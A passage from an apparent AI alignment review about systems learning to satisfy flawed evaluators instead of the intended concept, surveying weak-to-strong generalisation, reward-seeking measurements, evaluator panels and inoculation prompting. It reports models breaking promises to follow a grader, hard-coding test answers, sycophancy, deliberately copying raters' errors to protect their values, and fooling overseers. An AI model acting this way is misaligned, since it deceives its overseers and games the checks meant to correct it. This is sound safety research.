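The early concept also has to survive further training. Tyre suggested that a system that already cared about people, and knew that training could change it, might deliberately match the raters' errors to protect its values. He admitted that he had talked himself into "a bizarre scenario".

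Wentworth replied by distinguishing built-in urges from planning that uses concepts. He thought an intelligence is general roughly to the extent that it relies on such planning, so urges left over from early training should matter less in a capable AI than in people. He made an exception for an AI that first becomes dangerous after deployment, perhaps because somebody finds better prompts for it, since it might still rely largely on urges. Tyre pointed to GPT-4, which seemed to him fairly general but probably closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics. Tyre eventually said "maybe I buy it", though he added that things will probably be weird in ways he didn't predict.

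Turner used to rely on a similar argument about timing. He reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early, when the system does not yet know what reward is. He withdrew the argument in a later essay, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, because modern language models first train on large amounts of text and so already understand ideas like "reward" when reinforcement learning begins.

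That weakens Tyre's argument too but does not reverse it, because the same text also teaches the model about bodily autonomy, strawberries and honesty. Both concepts are available from the start, and both are simple to express. Some measurements bear on which of them the feedback strengthens.

### Whether students copy their teachers' errors

Researchers can measure how far a learner copies its teacher's mistakes if they have the true answers to compare with. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this by giving a small language model the evaluator's job. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and they trained a larger model on those labels. They then compared this student with a copy of the large model that had trained on correct labels, which they called the ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

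PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, then PGR is 50%. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
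| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | little improvement |

The students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which would not be expected from the argument from fit alone. The weakest result came from predicting preferences, the task developers use to build reward models. The "correct" labels for that task were themselves human preferences, so a PGR of 100% would mean the student had recovered people's verdicts, including any mistakes they made, from a small model's poor imitation of them.

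The students did copy some errors. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than this, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on the language datasets by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which developers in the real situation would not have.

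Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues call this surprising, since the larger students had more capacity to imitate and trained on the same objective. The result counts against the idea that a more capable learner always moves closer to the evaluator's verdict.

They also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, the student matched the truth better than it matched the labels it was trained on. The term helped less, or reduced performance, when the supervisor and student were close in size.

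Burns and colleagues caution that these results may not carry over to people. Their large models may have lacked the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas future systems will probably have detailed knowledge of human behaviour. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the third row of the table of features, which Yudkowsky's argument depends on most. The experiments also used limited data, and Burns and colleagues expect that straightforward training on unlimited weak labels would give perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

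#### Which errors get through

Later theoretical work has tried to explain when a student improves on its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on a result by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. The bound guarantees an improvement only if misfit is larger than ε. In this setting, the benefit comes from failing to fit the labels, so the bound guarantees no improvement for a student that reproduces every label.

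The effect of a teacher's errors also depends on what the student fails to fit. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) studies linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by adding up weighted features. The student inherits the teacher's errors one for one along the directions in the data that it learns, but filters out the teacher's noise along the weaker directions that it doesn't learn. If the teacher misses part of the target, the student can miss it too, even though it could have learned that part from better labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), another linear analysis, concludes that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is to a particular student, because only the errors that the student doesn't filter out do harm.

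Applied loosely to the strawberry example, this suggests that a student would filter out most of User2's finger slips but learn her mistakes about plastic fakes, because those mistakes depend on whether an object looks like a strawberry.

Some of the filtering comes from features of training that developers may not keep. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier explanations of the student's advantage: the student has more capacity than the teacher, has heavier or different regularisation (a penalty or constraint that discourages complicated fits), or stops training before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors. The paper's own analysis adds another factor, the number of examples the teacher labels. A developer who trains for longer on more labels may lose some of the filtering.

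*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It examines several methods, including the brief training on weak labels that Burns and colleagues advocate. In its framework, the model's starting knowledge and the weak labels are both biased, and combining them does not generally lead to the truth, however much data there is. The analysis is theoretical and concerns simplified models, but it fits the reward-modelling result better than it fits the result on language datasets.

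### Whether policies follow the grader

Weak-to-strong experiments mostly concern classifiers, whose learned concept is whatever their outputs track. For a policy, it also matters which concept guides its actions, and ordinary testing cannot determine that. A coding agent whose goal is to do what its developers intend will write the same code as one whose goal is to satisfy the grader, whenever the grader rewards the intended code.

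In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the evaluator's verdict from the intended concept by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call a model's behaviour reward-seeking when it depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

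They start with two copies of the same model. One copy trains further on invented articles, papers and textbooks which assume that the grader prefers some feature of an answer, while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both then do the same task. If the feature is f, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party prefers f and the grader doesn't

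The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for a model that sides with the other party. Højmark and colleagues could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often recognise such statements as a test and give whatever answer the testers seem to want.

The feature can be trivial, such as which of two equivalent loop styles the model uses. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints saved during a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the model was not just becoming more responsive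 to authority in general.

They found a similar pattern with honesty. In one evaluation, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
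|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning, and it sometimes acknowledged the conflict and then broke the promise. This is close to a real example of Wentworth's distinction, since the model had a workable concept of honesty but its behaviour followed the grader. It also counts against Tyre's hope that early habits persist, because sensitivity to the grader rose during training. The evidence on persistence is limited, though, since the run included no safety training and the model therefore had little reason to form a strong habit of honesty.

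*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes how Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated which party each version favoured. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. That version's average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

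The graders in this study are automated, and the o3 checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. The results do not show how strongly a chatbot trained on human ratings will tend toward sycophancy, which means telling its raters what they want to hear. A person's approval is harder to predict than an automated score, and a person may object to flattery.

There is less evidence about newer models, and it mostly concerns awareness of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes. A model's awareness of its grader may not affect its behavior, so this figure does not measure how often the model seeks reward.

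#### Does this refute Turner?

Turner's later essay separates two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers to a set of tests into its code. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He says researchers have observed "basically pure specification gaming", and that model statements such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" are ambiguous, because "to get higher reward" may just mean "to do well".

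Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise does not show this preference, because it completed the task. Højmark and colleagues give another example that comes closer, in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. But they picked this transcript by hand, and the model did not tamper with the grader. Their definition of reward-seeking also includes a model that seeks approval only as a means to something else.

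The dispute matters less for the strawberry than it might seem. An AI could make convincing plastic strawberries because they have earned it presses, without caring about the presses or knowing that User2 exists. Turner would call this specification gaming, but the designers would still have something that tracks User2's verdict instead of the fruit.

### How hard something searches for high scores

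In the dialogue, Tyre asks about a reward model that is only slightly wrong. Wentworth says that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly accurate everywhere. A model that fits familiar cases well but is spectacularly wrong on others is a problem, because a strong optimiser will search for those other cases. Tyre offered a milder example from his own life. At 20 he set out to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards light, fast books. This happened without any exotic cases, because page count captured only part of what he wanted.

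One commenter on the dialogue, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, argued that strong optimisation need not end badly. Write the score U as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an option and X is the evaluator's error. If V and X are independent, and extreme values of both are rare enough, then selecting harder and harder for U keeps on increasing the expected V.

For example, suppose the true value V and the error X each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option that scores u then has an expected true value of u/2. Picking the highest scorer out of 1,000 options gives an average true value of about 2.3, and picking from a million gives about 3.4. Searching more options therefore still raises the true value of the winner, even though half of its score is error on average.

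Now suppose that one option in 10,000 fools the evaluator into scoring it 100 whatever its true value. A batch of 1,000 usually contains no such option, so the average true value of the winner falls only slightly, to about 2.1. A batch of a million contains about 100 of them, so one of them will win, and its average true value is 0, the same as that of an option picked at random. Developers who tested the system with batches of 1,000 would see good results about nine times in ten.

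Another commenter rejected the formula as a description of real evaluators because it assumes that the score everywhere contains some of the true value, plus an error. A score could match the true value on familiar cases for reasons that stop holding elsewhere, and then the error would not be independent of the value. The original commenter conceded that independence is an extremely strong assumption, but thought the formula natural when the error stands for something specific, such as a way of tricking the overseer.

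A reward model that is adequate for choosing the best of ten chatbot replies could therefore be dangerous as the target of a long training run, which tries enough outputs to find the ones that fool the evaluator.

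## Choosing examples, labels and questions

Before training starts, the designers decide which objects User1 puts on the pedestal, how well User2 can see them, and what she records about each one. These decisions are usually easier to change than the learning algorithm, and they determine how many of User2's mistakes end up in the data.

### Labelling only what people can judge

Designers can start by leaving out the plastic fakes and collecting labels only for cases that User2 judges reliably, so that the system has no mistakes to learn from. Theorem 5.2 limits what this achieves, because error-free labels fit the evaluator's verdict as well as they fit the truth. The designers still depend on how the system handles the cases they left out, and hope for *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a model trained on easy cases also does well on hard ones.

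Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on hard questions after giving them easy labelled examples, hard labelled examples or none. Their main measure is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each word stands for accuracy on the hard questions after that kind of training. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard ones and 58% after easy ones, the SGR is 80%. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college science and mathematics, and Hase and colleagues ranked their difficulty mostly by human standards, such as school grade. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, but it was lower when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade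 questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

They also simulated labellers who got hard questions wrong twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data did. This supports leaving out cases that User2 often gets wrong. But the simulation varied only how many labels were wrong, and errors that follow a pattern could do more damage.

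*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) relied on the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. The researchers trained a reward model on the easier competition mathematics problems (levels 1 to 3 out of 5) and used it to choose between a language model's attempts at harder ones. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, their larger model scored 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. Their best result without a reward model was 46.4%, from a model trained on all five levels that gave the most common of its 256 answers.

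These results are some evidence against the evaluation simulator. A model that had learned from third-grade questions to answer like someone with a third-grade education would have done badly on college questions. But ten questions with correct answers contain very little information about the person who answered them, so little in them would have led the models to learn about that person. Hase and colleagues also note that they could test only on questions that people have answered reliably, which leaves out cases such as unsolved scientific problems.

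#### Newer results on easy-to-hard generalisation

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalisation. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

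P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. They split each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were mostly at neighbouring levels. As the gap grew, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same model with no extra training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* had a similar result for reinforcement learning: in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models that trained on easier problems "fail to generalize upward".

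This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to, because the two groups sorted the questions differently. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation in most datasets between what people find hard and what models find hard. Designers need to handle cases that people can't judge, so the human ranking is closer to what they need. A set of questions that people find easy probably includes some that models find hard, which might partly explain why easy data worked so well in 2024. Designers would have less reason for optimism if their examples were easy for both people and models.

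In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an obvious rival to the truth, which none of the experiments above did. They showed the model one right and one wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, and mentioned in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. They tried several ways of getting the model to identify the correct solution. One was an easy-to-hard method that trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Other methods used no labels.

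The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the character's opinion was present. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion stands out more in the model's internal activity. In another test, the methods had to judge whether statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. Almost every method's answers matched the political leaning of the statements better than their accuracy.

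This is a serious problem for the plan of labelling only easy cases. The number comparisons contained no errors and didn't involve anyone's opinion, yet a fact about what somebody believed still affected the answers on harder problems. But the experiments covered only prompting and probes, so they don't show whether training the whole model on easy labels would have the same weakness.

Keeping only the clear cases can also leave designers with very few bad examples. Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of computer commands, using training sets that were 99% or 100% safe sequences. They scored each method on how well it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on number comparisons did not use these training sets, and it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. No other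 method scored above 0.75.

Developers could measure all these failures only because they had the right answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses how to train AI systems on research tasks that are hard to supervise, points out that better evaluation of the hard task would let developers check whether an easier training task is a good substitute. To make that check, developers would still have to improve the evaluator.

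### Better-informed evaluators, and more of them

User2 would make fewer mistakes if she could pick up the fruit, smell it and cut it open. Her verdict E would then be closer to the truth S, and every fake she caught would become an example that counts against the evaluator predicate.

When a judgement is too difficult for one person, designers can sometimes break the task into smaller parts that people can check. This is one form of *scalable oversight*, which covers methods that help people supervise systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. For tasks that don't divide easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking several experts to judge the same case, each only from the perspective of their own field. Their answers can be *complementary labels*, which rule out an answer without giving the right one. For example, a cardiologist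 who can't identify a patient's illness may still be able to say that it is not a heart condition.

Designers can also ask several people the same question and average their answers. As Chew and colleagues' breakdown of labelling errors implies, this does nothing about errors that come from the case itself. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for panels of AI judges, and the same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose evaluator j's error on a case is

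e_j = c + u_j

where c is the part that all the evaluators share and u_j is the evaluator's own part, independent of the others. With J evaluators, the variance of the error in their average score is

Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Only the second term shrinks as J grows. If half of each evaluator's error variance is shared, ten evaluators are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no panel can exceed two. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators.

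#### Why agreement proves little

Disagreement between evaluators measures only their individual errors u_j, because the shared error c cancels out when one evaluator's score is subtracted from another's. Designers might use disagreement to find cases that need a closer look, since at least one evaluator must be wrong in each, but this would only help them find errors that averaging already reduces.

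Suppose ten people look at an object through the webcam and all score it 9 out of 10 for being a strawberry. The object may deserve a 9, or it may be plastic and deserve a 0, in which case all ten have made the same 9-point error. The scores don't distinguish between these cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that if you add some amount to the true quality of a case and subtract it from every judge's error, no score changes. Designers therefore can't identify a panel's shared errors from its scores without further assumptions or an outside check, such as cutting the object open.

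A stronger AI judge is an imperfect outside check, because if the designers treat its score as the truth, any mistake it makes will look like a mistake shared by the whole panel. Two reference judges with independent errors would solve this in theory, but the rankings from Afrin and Shihab's two reference models had a correlation of only 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an outside check is also hardest to find.

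Shared errors matter more when a system searches for high scores. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K options, the expected loss of quality compared with the best option is at most

2 √(2v ln K)

Here v measures the size of the errors in the panel's average score, and the bound holds only if large errors are at least as rare as on a bell curve with variance v. Going from 10 options to 1,000 makes the bound about 1.7 times as large. Adding evaluators reduces v, but only down to the level of the error they share. An option that fools everyone completely, like the one-in-10,000 case in the earlier example of optimisation, would either break that condition or require a v so large that the bound would be useless.

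Averaging still helps somewhat. Afrin and Shihab had a weak language model produce 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics test problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and the answer with the highest average score from five judges was correct for 10%. Across all the panels they tried, five judges did slightly better than single judges and overrated the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average at finding correct answers. This was a small test with one weak model, so it is better evidence that averaging leaves errors than of how large those errors usually are.

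A designer should therefore choose people or systems that make different mistakes as evaluators. For example, if evaluators are watching through a webcam, adding one person who is in the room would help more than adding nine people who watch through the same webcam.

### Asking which concept the designers meant

A capable system could notice that "strawberry" and "makes User2 think it's a strawberry" both fit the labels and ask which one the designers want. Yudkowsky calls this approach ambiguity identification, and its success depends on how the system asks.

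Suppose the system asks by running an experiment. It makes a realistic plastic strawberry, because the two concepts give different answers for that object, and puts it on the pedestal:

1. If the concept is "strawberry", the system expects no button press.
2. If the concept is "makes User2 think it's a strawberry", the system expects a press.
3. User2 is fooled and presses the button.
4. The system concludes that the designers meant the second concept.

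The system could even press the button itself while User2 is looking at an empty pedestal. The label would again be positive, which would favour the concept "whatever presses the button". These experiments always support the concept furthest downstream, because the system is interfering with the channel that was supposed to carry the designers' answer.

A more careful learner would allow for the possibility that User2 would press the button for a good fake whichever concept the designers had in mind. It would then learn nothing from the trial about which concept they meant, which is better than learning the wrong one.

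Yudkowsky suggests that the system could instead discuss the possible concepts explicitly, or describe a hypothetical case from several points of view, in enough detail for the designers to judge it. It might show them what the webcam would see, what the object would look like cut in half, how it was made and what User2 would conclude. The designers could then answer, "No, that's a plastic strawberry, and she would be wrong about it," and the system would get this information without anyone having to be fooled.

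The designers need several views because, with only the webcam image, they would be in the same position as User2 and would make the same mistake. The cross-section gives them information that she lacks. One answer of this kind can also be more useful than hundreds of ordinary labels, because labeling a farm strawberry or a lemon doesn't help separate the two concepts.

However, this approach requires the designers to trust the descriptions, so the system must already report accurately on at least some of what it knows. A system that had learned to give people convincing answers might leave out the cross-section. It could also learn a new evaluator predicate, "what the designers would say about this description", which would match the truth only if the descriptions included everything relevant.

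The system also can't ask until it has both concepts, and by then it may already be so good at fooling people that a real trial would go wrong. The designers would need to keep asking for descriptions as the system becomes more capable, rather than settle the concept once during development.

### Staying close to the positive examples

The designers could also leave the concept unsettled and use *conservatism*, where the system looks for ways of achieving its goal that are as similar as possible to the cases that received positive labels. In Yudkowsky's example, if User1 always bought the strawberries at the supermarket, the AI will try to get the same brand from the same supermarket. A plastic strawberry and a robot that runs to the button are both very unlike a trip to the shop, so the system would avoid them whichever concept it had learned.

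Conservatism works only if the comparison includes how the object came to be there, because a good plastic strawberry looks much like a real one on the webcam. It also needs correctly labeled positive examples. In the 1,000-case example, 36 plastic fakes have positive labels, so a conservative system could treat another plastic fake as an ordinary success. Conservatism therefore works best with the earlier advice to label only what User2 can judge reliably.

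The drawback is that the system can't do much that people haven't already done. It might fail to deliver a strawberry because the supermarket had run out of the usual brand, although a market stall next door was selling better ones. It would not grow a strawberry in a new way, even if the result would satisfy everyone. This matters little for routine errands, but people often want an AI system to do things they don't know how to do themselves. For a new drug or a proof of an open problem, there may be no positive examples that closely resemble the answer.

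Designers can loosen the requirement, for instance by accepting any strawberry that grew on an ordinary plant. Each loosening makes the system more useful but also gives it more room to find something that only looks right. To decide how far to loosen the requirement, designers would need some idea of when it would start to let in fakes, and they can't learn that from the labels alone.

### Describing the evaluator in the training data

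All the methods so far are meant to keep the system from learning about the evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the system learn about the evaluator. An ordinary model learns to produce a response from the case alone, f(x), but here the model learns f(x, d), where d is a written description of the evaluator who gave the feedback. After training, the designers supply a description of a better evaluator, one that never appeared in the training data.

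For the strawberry, some training labels might come with the description "saw the object through a webcam" and others with "held the object in her hand". The designers would later ask the system for the verdict of someone who had cut the object open, relying on it to work out how verdicts change as the evaluator gets better information.

#### Political even-handedness

In the first of two experiments, Harris and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on politically slanted answers. Another AI model had written each answer from one of four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt described the perspective of its answer. At test time, the prompt instead described an unbiased evaluator who treats all political views with equal rigour.

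They compared this with a model that trained on the same answers without descriptions, and with one that trained on shuffled descriptions that did not match the answers. A third AI model graded whether each system gave equally good responses to pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue:

| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers, no descriptions | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 3.5% |
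| Slanted answers, correct descriptions | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Original model, before this training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The correct descriptions recovered a little under half of the even-handedness that the slanted training had removed. If even-handedness were the only aim, not training the model at all would have worked better. The method is meant for cases where designers need the training for another reason and can't get better feedback. Harris and colleagues also warn that models from the same family wrote the answers and graded the results, so they take the results to show the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

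#### Agreeing with wrong sums

The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A user presented the answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Harris and colleagues simulated an evaluator who likes agreement, with a suggestibility score s that set the reward:

| | Model says "incorrect" | Model says "correct" |
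|---|---|---|
| User's answer is wrong | 1 | s |
| User's answer is right | 0 | 1 or s, whichever is larger |

During training, the suggestibility s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage of the maximum, between 33% and 100%. At test time, the prompt gave it as 0%.

The false agreement rate was 47.9% for a model trained without this information and 21.6% for one trained with it, averaged over nine runs each. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These rates seem to be shares of all answers, since false agreement and accuracy add up to 100% for the original model. About half of the users' answers were wrong, so a rate near 48% would mean the model agreed almost every time.

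The average combines very different results. Six of the nine runs learned to use the suggestibility score, while the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. If those three remained near 47%, the successful six averaged about 9%. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who trained a single model would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of no benefit. Harris and colleagues could tell which runs had failed because they knew the answers to the sums.

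The reward also made the task easier. Whenever s was below 1, as it was in about half of the training examples, the model earned more reward by correcting a wrong answer than by agreeing with it. Training therefore already favored honesty with less suggestible evaluators, and 0% suggestibility only extended that pattern. Similarly, in the politics experiment, an unbiased evaluator lies somewhere between the progressive and conservative ones. Neither experiment tested a flaw that *every* evaluator in the training data rewarded.

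#### Two objections

The first objection Harris and colleagues discuss is that the descriptions will contain mistakes, and the system may learn from them. For example, if the label is "held the object in her hand" but User2 was wearing thick gloves, the system may draw the wrong conclusion about what people can learn by touching a strawberry. They reply that it is easier to describe accurately how people gave feedback than to give feedback that accurately reflects what people want. This seems plausible for physical circumstances, such as which camera User2 used, but less obvious for her attention or unstated assumptions.

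The other objection is that the system may use the description only to identify who the evaluator is. "Held the object" might come to mean "one of the careful labellers from the second week of training". A description of a perfect evaluator would then match nobody, and the system might ignore it or fall back on the real evaluators it has learned about. Harris and colleagues expect the system to take the description at face value to some extent, because it often contains information the system can't get elsewhere, but they say they are uncertain about this and that it needs more work.

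### Asking for the flaw during training

*Inoculation prompting* also changes the training prompts, but it describes the bad behaviour instead of the evaluator. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected value and failed on other inputs. Without a special prompt, the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model cheated less on ordinary requests afterwards. With two of the four prompts they tried, it wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, although every training solution was a cheat.

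The idea is that a model can learn to cheat when asked to without learning to cheat in general. Wichers and colleagues also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, where every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score.

The method is sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". For the restaurant reviews, a precise description of the misleading pattern worked better than a vague one, and a prompt that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Tan and colleagues, a separate paper with the same main title, reports that changing a single word can make a large difference. It also reports that other prompts could bring the unwanted behaviour back fairly easily, so the model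 was still capable of it.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour. Prompts that bring it out more strongly usually inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth setting, none of the prompts brought out any cheating before training, so the test could not help choose between them, although some still worked.

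According to Harris and colleagues, inoculation tries to disconnect flaws in the feedback from normal use, while evaluation-conditioned training keeps the connection and uses it to extrapolate towards better behaviour. Nobody has yet compared the two methods in the same experiment.

### When designers can't describe the flaw

An inoculation prompt has to name the behaviour that the designers want to avoid. They can write "this labeller accepts plastic strawberries" only if they know about the plastic strawberries, and then they could often just correct the labels. A vague request such as "give answers that contain the usual human mistakes" could also cover errors nobody has noticed, but the restaurant review results suggest that vague prompts work less well.

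Knowing about the flaw may not be enough either. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The prompts were also weak in three setups that the researchers had classed as "unelicitable". A prompt can't easily bring out a habit that the model doesn't have yet or doesn't connect with any familiar description.

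Evaluation-conditioned training looks more promising here, because the designers could describe User2's circumstances without knowing which mistakes those circumstances cause. They know that User2 had one webcam and five seconds per object, even if they don't know that plastic strawberries exist. A system with a model of human vision could infer the likely mistakes from that description. It could then use its model of User2's psychology, which makes the evaluator predicate so easy to learn, to correct for those mistakes.

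For that to work, the training data has to include evaluators whose circumstances differ. If everyone used the same webcam, the system would have no examples of how a better view changes the verdict, and the designers would have to rely entirely on what it had learned elsewhere. In both of Harris and colleagues' experiments, the description stated the evaluator's flaw almost directly, as a political slant or a suggestibility score. A harder test would describe only the viewing conditions and check whether the system rejects fakes that had fooled every evaluator in its training data.

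## Constraining what the concept may depend on

Suppose the designers can't improve User2's 1,000 labels, and 36 presses for plastic fakes stay in the data. They could still try to change how the system learns from those labels, so that it learns "is a strawberry" even though that concept predicts fewer of the labels correctly. The system would then treat the 36 presses as mistakes instead of explaining them.

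### Blocking the path through the evaluator

Yudkowsky imagines an algorithm that builds a causal model with recognisable parts, such as those for the object on the pedestal, User2 and the button. The designers tell it to find a simple, direct relation between the object and the label that doesn't pass through the User2 part or anything that pushes the button. They don't have to describe User2's psychology, as long as the algorithm can identify that some parts of its own model are too complicated or too far downstream.

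His main worry is that the forbidden concept will come back in another form. The algorithm is still rewarded for predicting User2's presses, so it may move the same information into its description of the object. For example, it might learn "differs from a typical strawberry by less than 0.3 millimetres in shape and by less than a certain amount in colour". This property of the object doesn't mention a person, but if the tolerances match what User2 can see, it covers exactly the objects that would fool her. A ban that works during training may also fail once the system is advanced enough to find such properties.

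He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and lists several possible defences. An algorithm might detect when its description of the object starts to include properties of the viewer. Strong regularisation might collect all inference about User2 in the User2 part. Both would require a way to tell whether a property belongs to the object or the viewer, which is hard in the example above because the 0.3 millimetres could reflect User2's eyesight or the natural variation among strawberries. A tolerance that shrinks when a sharper-eyed person does the labelling would be a warning sign that it reflects eyesight.

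Yudkowsky also suggests capping the concept's complexity once the system has learned "strawberry" well enough. This would keep out a detailed model of User2, but not a wrong concept that is simpler than the intended one. For example, "looks like a strawberry from the outside" may well be simpler than a concept that also covers the inside of the fruit. A cap would also block legitimate improvements, such as learning that some strawberries are white.

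Finally, he suggests using a causal model too coarse to hide complicated properties without visible signs. People could watch for those signs as the system learns.

### Penalising the evaluation simulator

Christiano and colleagues examine similar ideas for the SmartVault's reporter. Their strategies mostly add a penalty R to the question-answering loss L, so that training minimises

L(θ) + λR(θ)

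where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Since they assume labels without mistakes, the direct translator and the evaluation simulator tie on L, and the one with the smaller R wins. With User2's labels, the penalty would also have to outweigh the gap of about 140 bits in fit.

They then look for a counterexample to each strategy, meaning a plausible predictor for which training would still favor the simulator. They reject a strategy if they find even one, whether or not they expect real predictors to work that way. A counterexample therefore shows that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but it isn't evidence of how often the strategy would fail.

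#### Complexity

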